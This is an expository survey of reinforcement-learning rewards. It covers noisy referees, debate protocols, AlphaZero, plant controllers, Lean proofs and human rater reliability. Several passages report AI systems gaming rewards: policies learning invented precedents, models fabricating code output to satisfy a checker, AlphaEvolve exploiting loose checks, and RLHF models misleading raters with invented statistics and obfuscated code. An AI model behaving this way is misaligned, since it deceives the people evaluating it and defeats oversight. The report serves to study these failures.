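Most human referees can discriminate to some degree but make mistakes. Let p be the chance that the policy's answer is correct, t the chance that the referee accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The expected reward is the sum of the two ways to get accepted:

p × t + (1 − p) × f = f + p(t − f)

If t is greater than f, the average reward rises as the policy becomes more accurate. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, a policy that is right 60% of the time earns an average of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60, one that is right 80% of the time earns 0.70, and a perfect one earns 0.80.

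The gap t − f is called Youden's index, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for how GRPO behaves with such a referee. If J is positive, correct answers eventually replace wrong ones. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. As long as J is positive, the referee's errors affect how long learning takes but not where it ends. A J of 0.5 means roughly twice as many training steps as with an error-free referee.

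A referee who accepts 30% of wrong answers can train a nearly perfect policy, as a cruder procedure shows. Suppose developers keep only the accepted answers and train the policy to reproduce them in the same proportions. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t/f, here 8/3. A policy that starts at 60% correct reaches 80% after one round, then 91%, then 97%. This works because the referee errs independently each time, so a wrong answer accepted in one round can be rejected in the next.

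Experiments support the direction of this result more than its prediction of full recovery. Rad and colleagues used artificially corrupted scores to train a model to write Python and found the predicted change of direction at J = 0. One study that Gupta and Joshi survey flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), and a model from the Qwen family still reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed at 30% flips (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also point out that a KL penalty can keep the policy from reaching full accuracy, in which case longer training may not close the gap.

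The bigger weakness is that the formula gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance, whereas a real referee usually finds some wrong answers more convincing than others. Suppose the tax lawyer accepts ordinary mistakes 30% of the time but accepts a memo with a confident, invented precedent 90% of the time. A policy that is right 60% of the time earns 0.60 for honest work. It earns 0.90 by inventing a precedent, which is more than the 0.80 it would earn if it were always right.

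An audit before training could easily overlook the problem. If the trick makes up 1% of the policy's wrong answers, the lawyer's overall f is 0.306 instead of 0.300, and J is a healthy 0.49. Applying the same keep-and-imitate procedure to this mixture gives:

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers using the trick | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.4% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 98.5% | 1.3% | 0.80 |
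| 43 | 49% | 51% | 0.85 |
| 60 | 11% | 89% | 0.89 |

Training succeeds for six rounds. After that, the ratio of trick answers to correct answers grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8 each round, and the average score keeps rising while accuracy falls. By the end, nearly all the wrong answers are tricks, so f is close to 0.9, which exceeds t, and J is negative even though the lawyer hasn't changed. Rad and colleagues note that t and f can change during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

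Tricks also have a greater advantage over honest work when tasks are hard. If the policy is right only 10% of the time, honest work earns 0.35, so a trick that works 40% of the time earns more. This adds to the problem shown in Leike's graph, because harder tasks both reduce the reward for honest work and make the work harder for people to judge.

Egashira and colleagues produced such a takeover in their arithmetic experiments by making the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and then invent its output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and mostly did the sum properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The outcome depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start of training and whether it tended to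 appear with correct answers. Rare habits that appeared with wrong answers disappeared. Correct answers always earned full marks in these experiments, so a trick could at best earn the same reward. A human referee who sometimes rejects good work is more exposed, because a trick can then earn more than a correct answer.

Errors of the opposite kind did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. Egashira and colleagues also periodically replaced the faulty checker with an accurate one. One accurate step in ten prevented most of the damage in the milder cases, but the collapsing model needed one in two. If this carries over to people, an occasional careful review by a better expert would help against some blind spots but be far too infrequent for others.

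Some flaws look exploitable but don't lead to a takeover. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is a useful check because its programming tests were weak to begin with, not sabotaged by researchers. It reports no growth in the share of wrong programs that passed, in any of three model families. In two of them, the share stayed flat instead of shrinking as the theory predicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet extended the mathematics of random errors to errors that a policy can learn to exploit under GRPO, so there is no general way to calculate in advance which flaws a policy will find.

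### How much one score can teach

Even a perfect referee conveys little in a single score. If an attempt passes with probability p, the average information in a pass/fail result is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result carries the most information at a 50% pass rate, an average of 1 bit. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a 10% pass rate and 0.08 bits at 1%. At 1%, each failure carries only about 0.014 bits because failure is expected, while a success carries 6.6 bits but comes once in a hundred attempts. These figures are the same whether the judge is a unit test or a tax lawyer.

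A referee's mistakes do the most damage on hard tasks. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, a score carries about 0.19 bits about whether the answer is correct when the true success rate is 50%, a fifth of what a perfect referee provides. When the success rate is 1%, it carries about 0.008 bits, a tenth of what a perfect referee provides at that rate. At 1%, the referee accepts about 30 of every 100 attempts, and on average fewer than one of those is correct.

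The speed of learning follows a similar pattern in the equations of Rad and colleagues. With a perfect referee, the rate of improvement on a question is proportional to (p(1 − p))^(3/2), where p is the policy's success rate. Improvement is fastest when the policy is right half the time, and about 127 times slower when it is right 1% of the time. At exactly zero, improvement stops, as in Verma's first training run, so the policy's starting ability also sets a ceiling.

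A human judgement costs far more than a unit test, but it can convey more than a pass or a fail. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so one ranking can carry up to 18.5 bits, and a written comment can point to the exact paragraph that went wrong. Training on a single number per answer discards most of the information in a comment.

### Debate as a way to help the judge

A person who would never find a bug in a large program can often confirm it once someone points to the line. Leike proposes to build on this by having people first train an assistant on tasks they can judge. The assistant then helps them judge harder tasks, which lets them train a better assistant, and so on. The difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant, which may miss bugs or, in later rounds, do work that nobody can check directly.

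Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose that two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides who won. Each model's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes and omissions. Irving and his colleagues use complexity theory to estimate which problems a judge could settle this way. They assume an idealised judge who can carry out any check that takes polynomial time. If one model presents an answer with a proof that this judge can check, the judge can settle the problems in NP. With a debate between two optimal players, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe that it is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

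A chess-like game shows how debate lets a judge decide claims whose full proofs are too long to check. Suppose a model claims that White can force a win within ten moves. If Black has 30 possible replies each time, a full proof has to cover up to 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, lines of play. In a debate, the model plays White against an opponent, and the judge follows a single game to see who wins. If both sides play perfectly, White wins within ten moves exactly when the claim is true, so one game settles a claim about every line of play. Problems in PSPACE can be written as this kind of game, with alternating moves and an easy check at the end.

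The result depends on perfect play. If White plays well but not perfectly, it may fail to win a winning position, and the judge will then reject a true claim. Finding perfect moves can take an astronomical amount of computation, so two trainable models may not settle every question that the theorem shows a debate could settle in principle.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, describe a dishonest debater who presents an argument with, say, a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong, without knowing which. The honest debater has good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step either, and a challenge to a random step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting it. The honest debater could tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, sound argument.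 The judge will therefore reject good arguments if they accept this objection and accept bad ones if they ignore it.

Later theory tries to limit how much computation an honest debater needs. *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that can use exponentially many. One debater writes out a computation, the other points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks that step. The judge only has to check a small, fixed number of steps. This works because the honest debater can redo the computation and find where the record is wrong. The protocols assume that the task can be written as an explicit procedure, possibly with calls to human judgement along the way. No one has written down such a procedure for a lawyer's sense that an argument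 won't persuade a court, and there may not be one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses hidden flaws more directly. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true, and the prover has to pick an estimate to contest. The estimator can spread its doubt across the thousand steps instead of having to locate the single faulty one, and the prover can win only by showing that a particular estimate is off. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the verdict on the main one. A long argument in which every step must hold fits this condition poorly, because a small doubt about each of a thousand steps adds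 up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

In these protocols, the judge assesses a small part of a piece of work instead of the whole, and must get that part right often enough for the protocol to work. If a debater can find a kind of false step that the judge accepts nine times in ten, training can favour that kind of step, just as it favoured the lawyer's invented precedent.

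## Case reports: chess, plant control and formal proof

The rules of chess determine who wins, so a player can't win with a persuasive false argument, as a debater can. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned only from the results of games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it with random moves and no knowledge of chess except the rules. It played both sides of every game, and each game ended with a score z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Nobody rated its moves or gave it examples of good play.

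AlphaZero has one neural network that does two jobs. Given a position, it outputs a probability p for each legal move and a forecast v of the final score. During training, the program ran 800 simulations before each move, each following a line of play from the current position. The simulations concentrate on moves that the network favours and that have turned out well so far, but they also explore moves the program has hardly tried. The share of simulations that go through each move, π, is usually a better guide than p because it takes account of what happens next. Training then adjusts the network to lower this quantity:

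(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the forecast with the result. The second pulls the network's initial estimate of each move toward what the search found. The third penalizes large network weights, θ, and c sets the strength of that penalty.

Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 30% and forecasts a score of 0.2, a slight advantage. If 600 of the 800 simulations go through the knight move, training moves its probability toward 75%. If the player goes on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the forecast for that position. The next search uses a better network, so it produces better targets.

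The forecasts also deal with the problem that one result covers many moves. Positions that often lead to losses get low values, so the search can avoid them long before the game ends. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent improves at the same pace and the result stays uncertain. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn nothing from the identical scores, just as a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score.

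Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of three games, including shogi, or Japanese chess:

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws and losses in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days of training | 60, 0, 40 |

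The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips that played the games. A person playing one-hour games without a break would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million.

AlphaZero's opponent in chess was Stockfish, a program already stronger than any human player. AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100, counting draws as half. This is a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale, which converts expected results into rating differences. Tord Romstad, a Stockfish developer, objected that DeepMind had used a year-old version with too little memory and a fixed minute per move, which kept it from managing its own time. DeepMind later played 1,000 games under conditions closer to a computer-chess championship. AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost 6, which reduces the lead to about 52 points.

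Go comes closer to a test of whether human examples hold a program back. The original AlphaGo, which beat world champions, had learned largely from millions of moves by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. Silver reports in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that it beat an earlier champion-defeating version 100–0 after about five million games against itself. DeepMind (2017) said it was strong because it was not constrained by the limits of human knowledge. But the new program also had one network instead of two and no hand-designed features, so the match does not isolate the effect of dropping human data. For a fairer comparison, the same paper trained a network of the same design to imitate experts. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one did, but played worse. That experiment still compares a machine referee with imitation,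 not with human refereeing. Testing human refereeing would require training a third copy on grandmasters' ratings of its moves, which nobody did.

### Language models at chess

A perfect referee improves a model only if the model trains with it. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 language models each play 30 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves. Only models trained to reason at length before answering won more games than they lost. Models without this training won an average of 0.7% of their games and lost 72% by failing to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly choosing an invalid move. Of the models tested against a chess engine, OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting was the strongest, with a rating of about 758. Kolasani and colleagues put human master level at roughly 2000.

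Models have improved a great deal since then. ChessBench LLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a table that includes models released up to November 2026, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among language models, with a rating of 2243 on the scale of the chess site Lichess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996. The table estimates that 2243 corresponds to about 2130 on the international federation's scale, the level of a strong club player. Gemini's rating is based on only 13 games and has a 95% interval of 2038 to 2449.

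Ratings from different tests are hard to combine. The same league table gives o3 a rating of 1334, while Chessdom (2025) reports an estimated human rating of 1686 from a contest on the data-science site Kaggle. The tests differ in their opponents, rating scales and instructions. Newer models are not always better. ChessBench LLM rates GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from September 2023, at 1643 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at no more than 523 on any of its settings. A program that moves at random is rated 400 in the same table. Differences in the number of recorded games in the models' training data may explain part of this.

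Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used GRPO to train three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. One reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The other was the probability of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by a chess network trained on 15 billion examples labelled by Stockfish. The graded reward usually worked better, because it gave a decent move a higher score than a terrible one. The all-or-nothing reward failed completely for two of the three models. Even with graded rewards, the models solved only 25 to 30% of test puzzles, compared with 66.5% for chess models rated 1800.

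Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of chess knowledge. When they gave the original models a position and up to five moves, none ever wrote down the resulting position correctly. The instruction-tuned versions picked the better of two moves 52 to 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Training two of the models on 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning before reinforcement learning didn't raise the plateau. Hwang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning cannot supply knowledge that a model didn't learn from its original training text.

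AlphaZero doesn't fit that explanation well, since it started with only the rules and learned the rest through reinforcement learning. But it also had a program to keep track of the board, a search that looked ahead, and training on 2.9 billion positions (700,000 batches of 4,096). The language models had to track the board themselves and trained on 19,200 positions. Their plateau is good evidence that a perfect referee isn't sufficient, but weak evidence about what a much longer run would achieve.

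The design of language models doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a model from the Llama family on chess data and estimated its rating at 2630, grandmaster level. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports that fine-tuning brought an 8-billion-parameter model's play close to that of much larger reasoning models.

A language model can also get the chess knowledge it lacks from a chess engine. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses AlphaZero's techniques. The combined model, Queen, first learned to answer questions about the board, using answers that a program generated and checked. It then improved in rounds. In each round, it analysed the positions that its most promising moves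 led to, merged these analyses into an explanation of the original position and trained on the result. Stockfish checked for bad moves. After seven rounds, Queen's rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess.

Most of that strength depends on the borrowed network. Novaknown (2026), in *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed*, reports from the same paper that the Leela network alone rates 2987. Without it, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 games. The network was there from the beginning, so the 900-point gain shows that the language model got better at using it, but the combination still plays worse than the network alone.

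A chess engine can score the move Queen recommends, but no rule of chess determines whether Queen's explanation is clear. Bhaskar and colleagues used a language model to judge fluency and coherence.

### Plant control

Trial and error is too risky in a live plant, so controllers learn mainly from simulators and records of past operation. DeepMind began with records in its work on cooling Google's data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from historical readings of thousands of sensors to predict a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its computers use. A site that draws 12 megawatts to supply its computers with 10 has a PUE of 1.2.

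Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid settings that would break the operating limits. Evans and Gao report a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. However, PUE doesn't count water, so a controller that optimised PUE alone could save electricity by evaporating more water.

The first system made recommendations that operators carried out. In 2018 DeepMind announced a version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read the sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the most efficient combination within the safety limits. It discarded actions whose effects it was unsure about, and the site's own control system checked each remaining instruction against the operators' limits. Operators could take back control at any time, but nobody rated the system's actions. Energy savings grew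 from about 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, as the system gathered more data.

Later trials at other sites produced smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial facilities. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each depends on how efficiently the site ran before.

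A simulator lets a controller try riskier actions during training. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues used one to train a controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold very hot plasma away from its walls. The controller reads the sensors and sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. No person could do this by hand, so it should be compared with the controllers that engineers design and tune for each plasma shape.

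The reward measured how closely the plasma matched a target position, shape and electric current. The training procedure converted each error to a score between 0 and 1 and combined the scores using weights the researchers chose. Crossing a physical limit, such as the maximum current in a coil, ended the attempt with a penalty. The researchers trained the policy only in simulation, then ran it on a real tokamak in Lausanne. It held several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

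This worked only because the researchers planned for errors in the simulator. Some properties of the plasma are uncertain, so they varied these during training to stop the policy from relying on one set of values. They also penalised the policy for entering conditions that the simulator was known to model poorly. Without such precautions, a policy can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, much as the memo writer exploited the lawyer's trust in invented precedents, and its high scores will disappear on the real machine.

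Coal-fired boilers are harder to simulate from physical equations, so *DeepThermal* (2021), by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, built its simulator from a power plant's operating logs. The reward combined combustion efficiency with lower nitrogen oxide emissions, and constraints kept quantities such as pressure within safe ranges. A simulator learned from logs is reliable only near conditions that operators have already tried. Training therefore discarded simulated results that changed a lot when the inputs changed slightly, and penalised those far from the recorded data.

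Zhan and colleagues deployed the system at four power plants in China. In the tests they describe, combustion efficiency rose by at most about half a percent, which would save roughly 5,000 tonnes of coal a year at a plant that burns a million. This is a useful improvement on skilled operation, but far smaller than AlphaZero's margin over human players. One reason may be that the limits that keep training safe also keep the policy close to what operators already do.

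All these figures come from groups that built the systems and chose where to try them. A company that tests such a controller and switches it off has little reason to publish, so the savings at a typical plant may well be smaller. None of the groups trained a second controller on operators' ratings to compare with the one that learned from measurements. Operators couldn't rate individual changes to coil voltages that change 10,000 times a second, but they could rate an hour of boiler operation.

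### Formal proof

In programming, a type describes what kind of thing a value is, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and a compiler rejects a program that uses text where it needs a number. Lean checks proofs in a similar way. A mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program, the kernel, checks that the types match throughout the proof. Larger programs that help write the proof may contain bugs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce.

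A training environment that uses Lean still has to reject unfinished proofs. Lean lets an author fill a gap with the word "sorry" and finish the proof later. It gives a warning but continues, so a referee that ignored the warning would give full marks for an empty proof. The referee also has to check that the policy hasn't changed the statement or added a convenient assumption.

The kernel can't detect a mistranslated theorem. Suppose a theorem is about odd primes greater than 2, but the translator types "even" instead of "odd". No even prime is greater than 2, so any claim about all such primes is true, and Lean will accept a short proof that every one is a perfect square. Other mistakes are easier to miss. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, making 3 − 5 equal 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without causing an error. Someone who knows both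 the mathematics and Lean has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, describes its training. A language model first translated about a million problems written in ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million formal statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and learned from those that Lean accepted. Mistranslations do little harm at this stage because an altered problem is still a valid exercise. AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it, and Lean can check the result exactly.

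Translation matters much more when people want the answer to a particular question. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's three included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. However, it took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original.

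Some mathematical problems, such as finding a better arrangement or a faster procedure, can be scored without a proof because a program can measure each candidate. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), works on such problems. A language model proposes changes to a program, evaluation code scores the new versions, and the better ones become starting points for further proposals. The scores determine which programs are kept but don't change the language model, so this is search guided by a machine referee, not reinforcement learning.

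AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications, so applying it recursively to 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Reporting how many problems they tried makes this stronger evidence than a list of successes, although they still chose problems that a program could score.

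The evaluation code has to be strict, because a program that approximates mathematics with rounded numbers may have loopholes that the mathematics itself does not. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that it could exploit loose numerical checks.

### Proofs that people still have to read

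In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results it had not formalised could contain errors. A mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement in each Lean proof matches the claim in the manuscript, and someone has to follow the whole argument for results without a Lean proof. Calculating the model's success rate would also require the number of problems it attempted.

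First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, fixes its problems in advance. For its first round, in February 2026, the organisers collected ten results that mathematicians had proved but not yet published, so that a model couldn't find the proofs online. AI systems solved at least six, but Moskowitz writes in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the proposed solutions were nearly impossible to check.

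The organisers ran the second round themselves, with ten new problems and a 24-hour limit. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems that coordinate several language models. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees reviewed each problem, and the grades ranged from essentially flawless to rejected. Some answers contained correct proofs that differed substantially from the human ones. Others were wrong, and some were correct but so clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, said the answers often had plenty of citations for routine steps but less detail for the hardest parts.

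Four systems attempting ten problems produced at most 40 answers. If all the referees worked both days, they did 60 days of expert work, or at least a day and a half per answer. At that rate, refereeing 722 manuscripts would take experts more than 1,000 days of work. Computing cost $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and nearly $4,800 for the most expensive system.

Lean could have replaced part of this work, but only after someone had translated the problems and proofs. Research mathematics often relies on definitions and theorems that aren't yet in Lean's library, so translating it is a substantial project. The referees also judged things that a proof assistant doesn't, such as plagiarism. Some answers were correct but followed published work so closely, without citing it, that a journal would have rejected them.

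Choosing what to prove is even further from having an automatic score. Srivastava told Moskowitz that a colleague had used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months, and that one of them was really good.

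## Experiments: how reliable human raters are

The mathematicians who graded First Proof's second round had two days for ten problems. Most people who score language models' answers work much faster, often spending about a minute on each. Experiments on this faster scoring have found that raters disagree with one another, that they approve wrong answers, and that each new batch of their judgements improves a reward model less than the one before.

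### How often raters agree

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts using 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. In an earlier project of this kind, raters had liked summaries that copied from the source, while the researchers thought the results were fairly poor. The 2020 team therefore trained its raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. On a subset of the comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

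InstructGPT's contractors also agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% that coin tosses would produce. This number alone doesn't show how good the raters are, because it fits at least two different situations. In one, every pair has a better summary and each rater independently finds it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73% when q is about 0.84, and a majority of nine raters would pick the better summary about 99% of the time. In another, everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs, and the rest are matters of taste that split people evenly. Agreement is then 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5, which is also 73%, but adding raters would not settle the 54% of pairs that are matters of taste.

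Raters can also agree because the same superficial feature impresses them. Stiennon and colleagues' models learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the advantage that human feedback gave their larger model over imitation alone. Most of the improvement, as raters judged it, therefore came from something other than length. After the researchers controlled for length, raters preferred the larger model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users roughly 65% of the time, about five points less than before.

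Lambert writes that an answer's opening words and formatting can also influence raters' choices too much. Developers can detect length and formatting effects fairly easily and correct for them in training. Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth, is harder to deal with because few people would think to mention it in raters' instructions. It is an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person is the one the model would flatter. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the raters behind current models agree.

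### Approving wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch. They cite earlier evidence that people approve flawed answers that are long, flattering or assertive. The evidence on assertiveness comes from *Human feedback is not gold standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023).

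Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. In the reading task, a model saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem, and an average of 34 unit tests determined whether the program was correct.

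Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

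Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models in separate runs. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers instead gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest official tests.

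| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

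Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. After the language model was trained with the first reward model, the freelancers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They had not been much better than chance before the training, so the experiment began with weak referees. More time would probably have helped them, since the official answers came from panels of three to five people with no time limit.

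The trained reading model used invented statistics and selective quotation, like the invented precedent in the tax-lawyer example. The original model also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with few helper functions, which led raters to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the original model's program failed the rater's tests but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

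Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. The results also weren't due to a few gullible people, because error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three cases. The programming result is the least secure statistically, with ten raters and a p-value of 0.049. The model in that case was also trained with a machine referee that imitated human habits, although real people gave the final verdicts.

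The most informative control used the correct answers as the reward. Models trained this way became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

A larger panel would probably not have solved the problem. On the programs, raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with the official tests, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If raters had made independent mistakes, their correlation with each other would have been only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). They must therefore have tended to misjudge the same programs, and averaging more verdicts does not remove errors that raters share.

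A detector that examines a model's internal activity did not help either. It did little better than guessing on these models, although a similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

The models in this experiment had about 7 billion parameters and are weak by today's standards. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on the same questions, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot. First Proof's referees graded answers from much stronger systems, but the project was not designed to measure how often referees err.

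### Overoptimization

In most RLHF, the policy trains against a reward model, which adds its own errors to those of the raters. Measuring the combined effect would take fresh human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human raters with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, or proxies. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

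They optimised in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy never changes. For both methods, they measured how far the answers had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.

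The average gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, closely followed these curves:

Best-of-n sampling: d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how quickly the score improves at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors undo the improvement. Their values depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from a theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

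The best-of-n curve stops rising where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
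| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first ten answers provide most of the benefit. Beyond 148 answers, adding more makes the selected answer worse on average, even though its proxy score keeps rising.

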